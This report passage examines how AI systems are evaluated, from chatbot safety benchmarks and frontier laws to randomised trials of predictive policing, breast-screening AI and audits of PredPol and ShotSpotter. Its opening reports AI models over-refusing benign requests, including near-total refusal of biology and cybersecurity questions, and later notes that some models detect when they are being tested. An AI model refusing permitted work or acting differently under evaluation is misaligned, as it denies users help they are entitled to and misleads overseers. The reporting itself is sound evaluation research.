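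Developers' own reports are more favorable. Anthropic says Opus 5's over-refusal rate is among the lowest of any recent model, although the model refused 64 percent of *GlobeBench*. Both can be true, because Anthropic measured the rate on its own set of harmless requests. Anthropic also reported very low over-refusal for Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But the testing firm Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. A buyer can't learn much from an over-refusal rate without knowing what the testers asked.

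Anthropic acknowledges a trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. It said Fable 5.1's classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses as a precaution because the model was more capable at hacking, though it expected fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity-related coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but refused more harmless ones too. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

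Over-refusal tests fill part of the gap that red-teaming leaves because they detect models that refuse everything, but they don't measure the quality of the answers a model does give. For example, a chatbot that gives every tenant the wrong deadline has an over-refusal rate of zero.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

If safety scores rise and fall with general ability, a good score is at least indirect evidence that a model performs well. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested this on dozens of models. It combined each model's scores on a dozen capability benchmarks into one number, then measured how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order. Many matched very closely. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which developers treated as a test of alignment with human preferences, compared with an average of only 0.68 between capability benchmarks.

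The researchers objected that a company could train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". For a buyer who wants to know whether the model works, the overlap on MT-Bench isn't evidence that a score for refusing dangerous requests would predict good answers. MT-Bench has graders judge how good a model's answers are, so it was largely a performance test to begin with.

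Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently, so tests labelled "bias" or "refusal" may not all measure the same thing. BBQ, a popular bias test, asks questions about people from different social groups and counts the correct answers. Its rankings were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. Developers of commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so the score they publish as a harm audit may measure reasoning instead.

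Wang and colleagues tested whether safety scores predict performance. They compared models' scores on three safety benchmarks with how well the models completed customer-service tasks for a simulated shop. General knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with task success. After controlling for general knowledge, they found no clear relationship between any of the safety scores and task success. The study covered about 19 models, all from 2024 and 2025, which was enough to detect only a strong relationship, so a weaker one may exist.

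One problem is the lack of agreement on what red-teaming is for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares accounts of red-teaming from industry and research, and finds that the exercises differed in their purpose, targets, resources and use of the findings. It warns that red-teaming could become "security theater" if companies and governments treat it as the answer to every risk. Vadlamani and colleagues make a related criticism of safety work in general, because much of it relies on researchers recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it. If unsafe behaviour is not defined beforehand, two competent teams can attack the same model and reach different verdicts, and an outsider cannot tell which is right.

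The format of the tests is also a problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68 percent of the safety benchmarks it reviewed use a single prompt and a single answer, while real conversations and attacks go on for longer.

### When the harm comes from success

Dangerous-capability evaluations, by contrast, test whether a model *can* do something harmful, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer network. Testers give the model that task or a safe substitute and measure how well it does. This is a performance test in which a high score is the bad result. It addresses the case described earlier, in which a system does harm because it works.

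The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, contains difficult practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. According to *RefusalBench*, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. The same score would be a warning to a biosecurity official and a recommendation to a vaccine laboratory.

These evaluations also have to separate a model's ability from its willingness to answer, while a harm audit can leave the two mixed together. For example, a tester who took Fable 5's overall *GlobeBench* score as a measure of ability would badly underestimate the model, because it refused most of the items. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a version with fewer safeguards, but outside testers often can't.

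A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that performance depends heavily on the particular prompts and examples in a test, so it is difficult to prove that a model can't do a dangerous task. A model that fails with one prompt might succeed with a better one. Some models can also detect when someone is testing them. OpenAI cautioned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

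The same caution applies to ordinary performance tests, but with different consequences. A law firm loses a useful tool if a test understates how well a model summarises contracts, while a developer whose test understates how well the model plans a cyberattack may release it with safeguards that are too weak.

### What the frontier laws require

Three US states have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. None requires proof that a model is useful.

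California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that could kill more than 50 people. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. When a developer releases a new model, it must also state the model's intended uses. That is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a statement of what a model should do, but the developer doesn't have to provide evidence that the model works for those uses.

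New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, adds annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Like the rest of the law, the audits will concern safety.

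Developers will still need to measure some kinds of performance to show that their models are not too dangerous to release. These laws can therefore lead a company to test how well its model designs a virus without requiring it to test how well the model explains a tenancy agreement. The priority is defensible because helping someone design a virus could do far more harm than giving a wrong answer about a tenancy.

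### Tests of usefulness

Most tests of whether general-purpose models do useful work come from people with no oversight role. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published one called *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center.

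GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, so an employer that relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer either. Epoch's grades measure how well the models do Epoch's work, and a hospital or a bank might rank the models differently. But unlike most published scores, the grades are based on a real job and come from people who know what a good result looks like.

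Government bodies occasionally test usefulness too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is better known for checking whether models can assist with cyberattacks or weapons, but it also studied people who used chatbots to look up political issues. About one in eight voters had done so around the 2024 general election. People who used chatbots learned roughly as much as people who used ordinary search engines. The institute compared what people knew after using one tool or the other, so the study provides evidence of an effect on users.

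The British result is consistent with the American voting test, because a model may be good enough for one use and not for the other. People can learn a good deal about immigration policy from a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, since one error among many facts does little damage, but an error about a registration deadline can keep someone from voting.

Singapore's 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot tested both for harm and for whether systems worked. The AI Verify Foundation and the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested applications rather than the underlying models. One application summarised medical reports for a hospital, where leaking a patient record and missing a finding are both serious failures. The organisers advised testers to start with the risks that matter in a particular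 setting instead of a standard list. But participation was voluntary, and organisations willing to let outsiders test their software are probably more careful than most.

### The defence that a model has no single job

A general-purpose model has no single stated job, so developers have a good reason for not proving that it works. One customer uses it to fix software, and another uses it to practise Portuguese. Nobody could write a performance test for every use. The EU AI Act's definition of performance has the same problem, because it refers to a system's intended purpose. Many of the harms that red teams look for depend less on the customer. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whether they come from a tutoring service or a coding assistant, so it makes sense for the developer to check for them once, before anyone builds on the model.

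General capability scores are not a substitute for testing whether a system works. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks labelled "reasoning" agreed with "knowledge" benchmarks about as well as with one another, so a high reasoning score may show little more than skill at benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that benchmark results often fail to predict performance in real use.

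But the defence covers only the model, not everything sold with it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now draws on Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles registration deadlines and polling locations with election officials. A company that offers this information has given its product a specific function, which anyone can test by comparing the answers with the official ones. The States United Democracy Center ran a similar test earlier in the year and found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes independent audits of the quality of chatbots' voting advice, which would make such tests a form of oversight.

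The test is easier still when a chatbot does only one thing. The University of Maryland built VIOLETS to answer questions about voting, registration and election procedures. Its researchers planned to check the accuracy of its answers before the 2026 election and then run a randomised trial. Some participants would ask the chatbot, some would search official election information, and a control group would answer questions unrelated to elections. This design separates the benefit of the chatbot from the benefit of reading the official information, so it could show that VIOLETS is accurate but no better than searching that information directly.

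## Field trials in policing and medicine

The planned VIOLETS trial would test how a chatbot affects its users, and researchers have already run similar trials on crime forecasts and medical AI. In a field trial, people use a system in its real setting, and researchers compare the results with those of an alternative, a comparison that harm audits and accuracy tests don't make.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is difficult because people act on the forecasts. Suppose software forecasts a burglary on a certain block, officers patrol it all evening, and nobody breaks in. The patrol may have deterred a burglar, or the forecast may have been wrong, and the crime records would look the same in both cases. Forecasts will therefore seem less accurate as patrols prevent more of the predicted crimes.

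Comparing crime before and after doesn't solve this. The think tank R Street recounts how the Atlanta police tried PredPol, the best-known forecasting product, in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8 and 9 percent in those two zones and rose in the others, so the department bought the software for the whole city. But if the police picked zones where crime had been unusually high, crime would probably have fallen without the software.

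Random assignment deals with this problem by letting chance decide which districts, days or patients get the system. If enough are assigned, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. A trial that assigns days can compare the same officers on the same streets, but a patrol on Monday may deter a burglar on Tuesday, when the system is off. Assigning whole districts largely avoids this carryover, but a city has few districts, so the two groups may not be alike.

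### Los Angeles

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested an algorithm adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the risk of crime in each square of a map as:

risk at time t = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual crime rate, and the sum adds a temporary increase for each past crime, at time tᵢ. Each crime triggers θ more on average, and ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades.

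Between November 2011 and January 2013, the algorithm and a police analyst each marked squares 150 metres wide on maps of three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, usually 20 per shift. A random draw then decided which map officers would get for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. They were told to spend spare time in the marked squares. The trial covered 510 days in total across the three divisions.

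The algorithm forecast crime more accurately than the analysts did. On days when officers used the algorithm's maps, its squares contained 4.2 percent of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, compared with 2.2 percent for the analysts' squares on days when officers used theirs. The researchers ran a similar comparison in Kent, England, but the police there never patrolled the squares, so it tested only accuracy.

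The paper's best-known figure, a 7.4 percent reduction in crime, comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the squares with days when they spent less. The US Justice Department's research site CrimeSolutions wrongly presents it as an advantage over patrols that used analysts' maps. With the algorithm's maps, 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, out of the roughly 58 that the model predicts with no patrol in the squares.

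Per 1,000 minutes of patrol, the estimated reduction was 0.98 crimes with the algorithm's maps (standard error 0.43) and 0.47 with the analysts' maps (standard error 0.51). The analysts' result was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the algorithm's maps were better at preventing crime. The difference between the two estimates is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.67 if they are independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

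The trial also didn't randomize how long officers patrolled. They went to the squares when they had no calls to answer, and a day with many burglaries leaves less spare time. Crime could therefore be lower on days with more patrol time even if the patrols prevented nothing. The size of the estimated reduction, 7.4 percent, is another reason for caution. In the one Los Angeles division where the researchers checked the algorithm's squares on days when officers had the other map, those squares contained 4.7 percent of crimes. Preventing all of them would have reduced crime there by no more than that, unless the patrols also deterred crime on nearby streets.

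A simpler test is to compare total crime on days with the algorithm's maps and days with the analysts', since each day's maps were chosen at random. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's maps and 347 on 62 days with the analysts'. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm's maps and 8.9 with the analysts'. (The published totals for the third division leave out some of the analyst's shifts.) These figures don't show a benefit, but daily crime varied so much that they could miss a small one.

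Two of the paper's seven authors co-founded PredPol, three sat on its advisory board, and the other two worked for the police forces in the study. These ties are a reason to want an independent replication, though the paper discloses them and includes the numbers needed to question its main claim.

### Shreveport

The research organisation RAND evaluated a similar comparison in Louisiana in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The Shreveport police built their own model, which estimated each block's chance of having at least one property crime in the coming month. They grouped six districts by crime level and randomly chose three to use the forecasts. From June to December 2012, officers in those three districts worked overtime on the blocks that the model flagged. Officers in the other three also worked overtime, but at places where property crimes had recently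 clustered.

Districts with the forecasts had, on average, about 40 fewer property offences than in the same months of 2011, and districts without them had about 24 fewer. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so RAND found no evidence that the forecasts reduced crime.

RAND couldn't rule out a useful benefit either, because the trial had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually want at least 80 percent power, but this trial's tests had 10 to 30 percent. The trial could reliably detect only a drop in crime of about 30 percent or more.

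The patrols also dwindled, as officers' overtime on the project fell from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to just over 400 a month after that. In the first four months, crime in two of the forecast districts fell by 35 percent compared with their matched districts. These two shared a commander, whose officers questioned neighbours after a crime and looked for people with serious records. RAND warns that this early fall may have been chance, and says it can't separate the effect of the tactics from that of the extra hours. The map may have contributed little. It changed little from month to month, and RAND staff who rode along with these officers heard them say they already knew where the hot spots were.

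### Philadelphia

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, mainly wanted to know what officers should do with a forecast. Their software, HunchLab, picked three cells, each about the size of a city block, in each police district for every eight-hour shift. The researchers randomly assigned 20 districts to four groups of five. In one group, officers heard about the cells at roll-call. Two other groups also sent a dedicated car to the cells, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The last group policed as usual and couldn't see the forecasts.

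Over three months in 2015, districts with marked cars had 31 percent fewer property crimes in and around the cells than districts that policed as usual. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208), and the 95 percent interval ran from 73 percent fewer crimes to 78 percent more. Neither telling officers about the forecasts nor using unmarked cars made a measurable difference. A second three-month phase, on violent crime, showed no reduction, but there were too few violent crimes for a useful test.

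Even if the 31 percent is real, it represents few crimes. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Ratcliffe said that it amounted to three crimes in three months across three patrolled cells. A forecast for a small area is specific enough to act on, but its effect is hard to detect because so few crimes happen there. On about 40 percent of days, a whole control district had no property crime during the shift. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe point out that Philadelphia had a higher property crime rate than Chicago or Los Angeles, so a similar trial in a city with a lower rate would have even fewer crimes to count.

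### The value of the forecast and the value of the patrol

These results differ partly because the trials asked different questions.

| Trial | Assigned at random | Alternative to the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 510 days | Similar patrols using an analyst's map | Better forecasts, nearly equal crime totals in two divisions |
| Shreveport | 6 districts | Overtime operations at recent hot spots | No significant difference |
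| Philadelphia, marked cars | 10 of the 20 districts | Ordinary policing | 31% fewer property crimes, not significant |

In Los Angeles and Shreveport, officers in both groups went to places where someone expected crime, so the trials mostly tested whether the software chose better places. In Philadelphia, one group got a forecast and a dedicated car, while the control group got neither. A car that patrolled three blocks chosen by an experienced sergeant might have done just as well.

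That is plausible because patrolling places where crime is concentrated has a good record without any forecasting software. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a review in which 80 percent of interventions at crime hot spots reported noteworthy reductions. R Street concludes that place-based forecasting has mostly worked by reproducing this approach, so it is hard to isolate what the algorithm adds. A trial could separate the algorithm's effect from that of the extra patrols by sending extra cars to areas chosen by the software in some districts, to areas chosen by an analyst in others, and to none in a third group, but none of these trials included all three groups.

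Few studies in the wider literature test whether place-based forecasting works in the field. At the National Academies workshop, Youngsub Lee of University College London presented a review of 161 studies of such forecasting. Only six used randomisation and real-world testing, and only three of those also checked whether crime moved elsewhere. The other 155 tested predictions on past data, so they could measure accuracy but not effect. Some of the six are only loosely about forecasting crime, including one that measured traffic accidents, and the six don't include the Los Angeles trial. Lee thought that forecasting models can reduce crime, but that the evidence isn't yet strong enough to offset the concerns about them.

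### Chicago's list of people

Software that flags people is harder to test than software that flags places, because a police force may not want to leave someone it considers dangerous off its list. In 2013 the Chicago police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List of those at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The model counted how many homicide victims each person was linked to, either because the two had been arrested together or because both had been arrested with the same third person.

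*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) tested whether the list reduced shootings. The police would not assign people to it at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 other people with links to homicide victims. They gave more weight to those who resembled the people on the list in age, arrest history and risk score.

People on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because some officers used the list to find suspects. Homicides in the city were falling, but the decline had begun before the list came out.

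This design is weaker than a randomised trial. Police staff used their own intelligence to choose among people with high scores, so those on the list may have been in more danger than the records showed. That could hide a benefit and could also explain some of the extra arrests.

The police also did little with the predictions. District commanders got a list of names but no clear instructions, and most districts told officers only to make contact with the people listed. Researchers observed presentations at the department's performance meetings, and more than two-thirds of these didn't mention the list. The study is therefore good evidence about what Chicago did in 2013, but it can't show whether a prediction combined with real help would have protected anyone.

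The model was also limited in whom it could identify. Only 16 percent of the 405 people killed in the following year had an arrest link to an earlier homicide victim, so a model that looked only at those links couldn't have singled out the other 84 percent. Saunders and colleagues illustrate how a large gain in accuracy can be almost useless. If a new method finds six future killers per 100,000 people instead of one, it is six times as good, but the police would have to reach 100,000 people to prevent at most six homicides.

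### Breast screening in Sweden

Medicine has a better example of a system that helps. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, a team led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each woman's images for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the images with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

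With AI support, radiologists found 338 cancers, compared with 262 under standard reading, and did 44 percent fewer readings. False alarms rose only slightly, from 1.4 to 1.5 percent of women.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. A good screening programme should leave few of these. The AI group had 82 and the other group had 93, according to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening caught 81 percent of cancers with AI and 74 percent without it.

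The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore didn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers, but it showed that AI was unlikely to increase them by more than 20 percent, the limit the researchers had set in advance. For a health service short of radiologists, this is strong evidence of a benefit, because screening with AI found more cancers with much less work, although it is still unknown whether fewer women die.

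The design also let the researchers answer the question that the Philadelphia trial left unresolved. Both groups of women had the same X-ray examination, but radiologists read the two groups' images in different ways. The researchers could therefore attribute the extra cancers detected to the new way of reading, which includes the software and the rule for when a second radiologist looks.

### Accurate tools that changed little

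A similar idea had less success in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias* (Mangas-Sanjuan et al., 2023) reports a trial in Spain that randomly assigned 3,213 people who had tested positive for blood in their stool to an examination with or without such software. Doctors using the software found more small growths. But they found advanced growths, which are already cancerous or the most likely to become so, in 34.8 percent of patients, compared with 34.6 percent without the software. Doctors were probably already finding most of the advanced growths on their own.

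Other tools do well when tested alone but not when people use them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written accounts of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what the patient should do. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home.

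When the researchers gave the accounts directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. People using the same models named one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than the control group. Many left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The three models are now old, and users might get better questions from a newer one. The people in the study also weren't actually ill. Still, an accuracy test of the models alone would have been very misleading about how much they helped people.

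### Cost, delay and who asks for a trial

British police forces now face more questions about their AI tools than most employers or hospitals do, but few concern what the tools achieve. Bland, in *Beyond Responsible AI* (2026), an essay for the Society of Evidence Based Policing, argues that a tool may be accurate, lawful and free of bias without helping to solve the problem the police bought it for. Forces increasingly have to complete a Responsible AI Checklist to get funding. The checklist covers whether a tool is technically valid and whether its use is lawful and proportionate, but not what effect it has had.

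Bland's main example is live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Researchers, courts and regulators have examined its accuracy, error rates for different groups and legality. A chief officer cannot tell from this work alone whether the force would do more good by spending the money on ordinary neighbourhood policing instead.

Bland asks police forces to report the effects of their tools, including failures, in a common format, with stronger evidence for riskier uses. Bland doesn't want a randomised trial before every deployment, which would make little sense for an assistant that answers questions about holiday entitlement. The proposal is a reasonable compromise, though a common format won't help much if the evaluations have no good comparison group.

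Trials are slow and can be expensive. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021, and its results on interval cancers came out almost five years later. Shreveport's analysts made their forecasts and maps by hand, which RAND judged too much work to sustain beyond about six months. A trial can be cheaper when a police force can't give a new tool to every district at once. The force could draw lots to decide which districts go first, then compare them with those still waiting.

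Products can also change faster than researchers publish. The Chicago model was on its fourth version by the time its evaluation was in print. HunchLab's maker sold it to another company in 2018, before the Philadelphia results came out, and the files showing which data had driven its forecasts were no longer available. These changes make the results less useful for judging current products, but they matter less for findings about people, such as the finding that telling officers about a forecast at roll-call made no measurable difference.

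Trial results may not transfer to other places. MASAI tested one company's software in a Swedish programme where two radiologists normally read each image. In the United States, usually only one does, so the same software couldn't save as much work there. In policing, a forecast that beats an inexperienced analyst may add nothing in a department whose officers already know the hot spots.

No oversight body made any of these trials a condition of selling or using the software. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, paid for the Shreveport and Philadelphia experiments, but other cities could buy forecasting software without running an experiment. Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity funded MASAI, which tested software already on the market. In Chicago, the police could turn down random assignment and still use their list.

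## Retrospective checks of systems already in use

A cheaper way to test a system is to compare its old outputs with what happened next. This doesn't require assigning districts or patients at random, and an outsider can do it if the records exist. It measures how accurate the system was in the place where it was used.

### Plainfield, New Jersey

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. Two years later The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, checked the company's forecasts for Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people. Its journalists had found the forecasts on an unprotected cloud server linked from a Los Angeles police web page.

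Between February 25 and December 18, 2018, the software made 80 forecasts a day for Plainfield. Each forecast was for a type of crime, a police shift of about 11 hours and a box about 500 feet square. The journalists counted a forecast as correct if someone reported that type of crime in that box during that shift. Because some addresses were imprecise, they enlarged the boxes to 600 feet, which slightly favoured the software.

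They first removed the 129 boxes that police cars had visited, because a patrol might have prevented the forecast crime. That left 23,631 forecasts. The exclusion hardly affected the result in Plainfield, where officers visited fewer than one box in a hundred and officials said even those visits were coincidences. In a city whose officers followed the software, it could distort the result, because the remaining boxes would be those officers were too busy to visit or thought unpromising.

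The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* and its published method give these results:

| Type of crime | Forecasts | Correct | Crimes reported | Crimes that matched a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All types forecast | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 (10%) |

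Geolitica did not respond to the findings and was about to close. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired its engineers but said it had not bought the code that predicts crime. Geolitica's software cost the Plainfield police $20,500 in the first year. Captain David Guarino said the department had rarely used it, "if at all", and could have spent the money on a mentoring programme for children. But Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who described training more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes.

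### What the hit rate means

No forecaster could have achieved a success rate much above 0.6 percent with so many forecasts. Even if each of the 139 robberies and assaults had matched exactly one of the 5,722 forecasts, the rate would have been only 2.4 percent. The software made 80 forecasts a day for types of crime that together occurred about once a day in Plainfield.

Comparing the software with boxes chosen at random is more informative. The Markup says the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" but gives no calculation. Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for about 465 600-foot-square boxes. The software made 19 robbery and assault forecasts on an average day, each lasting just under half the day, so they covered about 2 percent of the city's space and time. By this rough calculation, random boxes would have correctly predicted about three of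 the 139 robberies and assaults, compared with the software's 20.

That is about seven times better than choosing at random. The burglary forecasts were much weaker. They covered about 3.4 percent of the city's space and time, so random boxes would have contained about four burglaries. The software's boxes contained eight, a difference small enough that it could be luck.

But random boxes are a low standard, because some of them land on streets where hardly anything happens. A police analyst would start with a map of last year's crimes. The Markup mentions a Seattle study in which half of all reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks, or about 11 times the average per block. If robberies in Plainfield were as concentrated, a fixed map of the worst blocks might have done better than the software. The Seattle figure overstates how well such a map would do, because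 it covers all types of crime and is based on blocks chosen in hindsight. The Markup has posted its data and code, so anyone with Plainfield's crime reports for 2017 could compare the software with such a map directly.

Crimes that nobody reported are missing from the check. In a 2019 government survey, only 41 percent of victims of violent crime said they had told the police. If unreported robberies and assaults fell inside the boxes as often as reported ones, the true success rate would be about 1.4 percent instead of 0.6. Random boxes would improve by the same proportion, so the software's advantage over them would change only if unreported crimes happened in different places from reported ones. White victims are less likely to report crimes, and the software made fewer forecasts in white neighbourhoods, so the check may have left out many crimes that the software failed to predict, which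 would make the software look better than it was.

The boxes that officers visited don't show whether patrols deter crime. Nobody reported a matching crime in any of the 44 visited boxes with a robbery or assault forecast, but at a forecast success rate of 0.6 percent, zero is the most likely result even if the visits made no difference.

### The racial audit came first

The Markup had already audited the same product for harm. With Gizmodo, it analysed 5.9 million forecasts for 38 police forces and sheriffs' departments. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reported that the software made more forecasts for places with fewer white residents and for poorer places.

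Julia Angwin, The Markup's editor, explained the choice of method in *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021). The reporters wanted to compare the forecasts with real crimes, but almost no agency would give them enough information about where officers had patrolled. "So we settled on a disparate impact analysis", Angwin wrote. That analysis needed only the forecasts and census data. The reporters already had the Plainfield patrol records, but the records showed so few visits that the reporters assumed the file was incomplete. They learned only at the end of their reporting that officers really had ignored the software.

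PredPol's chief executive replied that the software mirrored reported crime, and that changing it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". This defence depends on the forecasts being accurate. The company's founders had estimated in 2018 that their algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino people in Indianapolis up to 400 percent more than white people. They described a fairer version that would be less accurate, though possibly still better than hot-spot maps drawn by people. A city can't judge that trade-off without knowing how accurate each version is locally.

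### Inspectors in Los Angeles and Chicago

Official inspectors can get records that journalists can't. In *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the Los Angeles Police Commission's inspector general examined PredPol and LASER, a programme that combined a list of "chronic offenders" with zones for extra patrols.

The Los Angeles police used PredPol to forecast vehicle-related crime, which fell by 3 percent from 2017 to 2018, while officers' recorded time in PredPol's boxes rose by 41 percent. But the department had two systems for recording patrol time, and their figures differed widely. In the Devonshire area, the first showed 3,877 hours and the second 901. In Harbor, the first showed 9 hours and the second 373. The inspectors abandoned a more detailed analysis.

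Three LASER zones contained police facilities, and cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of the programme's recorded patrol time. In January 2019, 74 percent of visits to PredPol boxes lasted less than a minute, probably because many officers were just driving through. Violent crime fell by 5 percent in the LASER zones and by 4 percent outside them.

The inspectors warned against drawing strong conclusions about either programme and recommended independent evaluations. They didn't compare PredPol's forecasts with where crimes later happened, so they tested neither its accuracy nor its effect on crime. The review didn't satisfy people worried about harm either. In MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*, Jamie Garcia of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition objected that the review ignored the people the programmes had targeted. The police ended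 LASER in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020, according to the R Street Institute.

An evaluation of the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subjects List found no protective effect. The Chicago Police Department (2016) replied that the researchers hadn't evaluated the prediction model itself, and that the department now had an improved fifth version. In *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the city's inspector general reported that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five. The department had received $3.8 million in federal grants for the models, and under the terms of one grant extension, the money was to pay for such an evaluation.

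The inspector general called the scores "unreliable", meaning that they were a poor basis for police work, not that they were unreliable in the statistical sense. Some records showed people committing crimes after they had died. The model also scored only people the police had arrested, although it was supposed to predict victims as well as offenders. A shooting victim with no arrests therefore had no score, while someone arrested for speeding could have one.

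The scores also stayed the same from August 2016 to January 2019, which was bad for police work but ideal for a retrospective check. The inspectors could have taken the scores for nearly 400,000 people and counted who was involved in a shooting over the next 18 months, the period the model was designed to forecast. Their advisory, published after the police had shut the programme down, contains no such count.

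Other police forces seem to have done no more. MuckRock, a news site that specialises in public records, sent requests to more than 50 agencies that had used predictive policing software. According to Better Cities' *Policing by algorithm*, which republished the article, some agencies supplied contracts, training materials or papers by PredPol's makers, but none that replied could provide a validation study. Some agencies hadn't replied, so they may have measured accuracy. Captain Brian Bubar of San Pablo, California, remembered the police chief saying at a briefing that the software was "going to reduce crime".

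### Gunshot detectors in New York

New York City's comptroller, who audits city agencies, measured the performance of ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire. Staff at SoundThinking, the company that makes it, review the sounds before alerting the police. ShotSpotter is easier to check than a system that predicts shootings, because it detects them once they have happened. By mid-2023 the police had paid more than $45 million for it.

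The contract set a target of 90 percent, using this formula:

performance = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

Every alert counts as a success in ShotSpotter's score, even if the sound was a firework. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five others, so it scored 105/135, or 78 percent. Another 165 false alarms would have raised the score to 270/300, or 90 percent, and met the target.

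For its 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the New York City Comptroller's office counted how many ShotSpotter alerts were confirmed as shootings. The share ranged from 8 to 20 percent in the months it sampled. If a fifth of Manhattan's alerts in February 2022 were real shootings, ShotSpotter caught 21 shootings and missed 30. Its detection rate would then be 41 percent instead of 78 percent.

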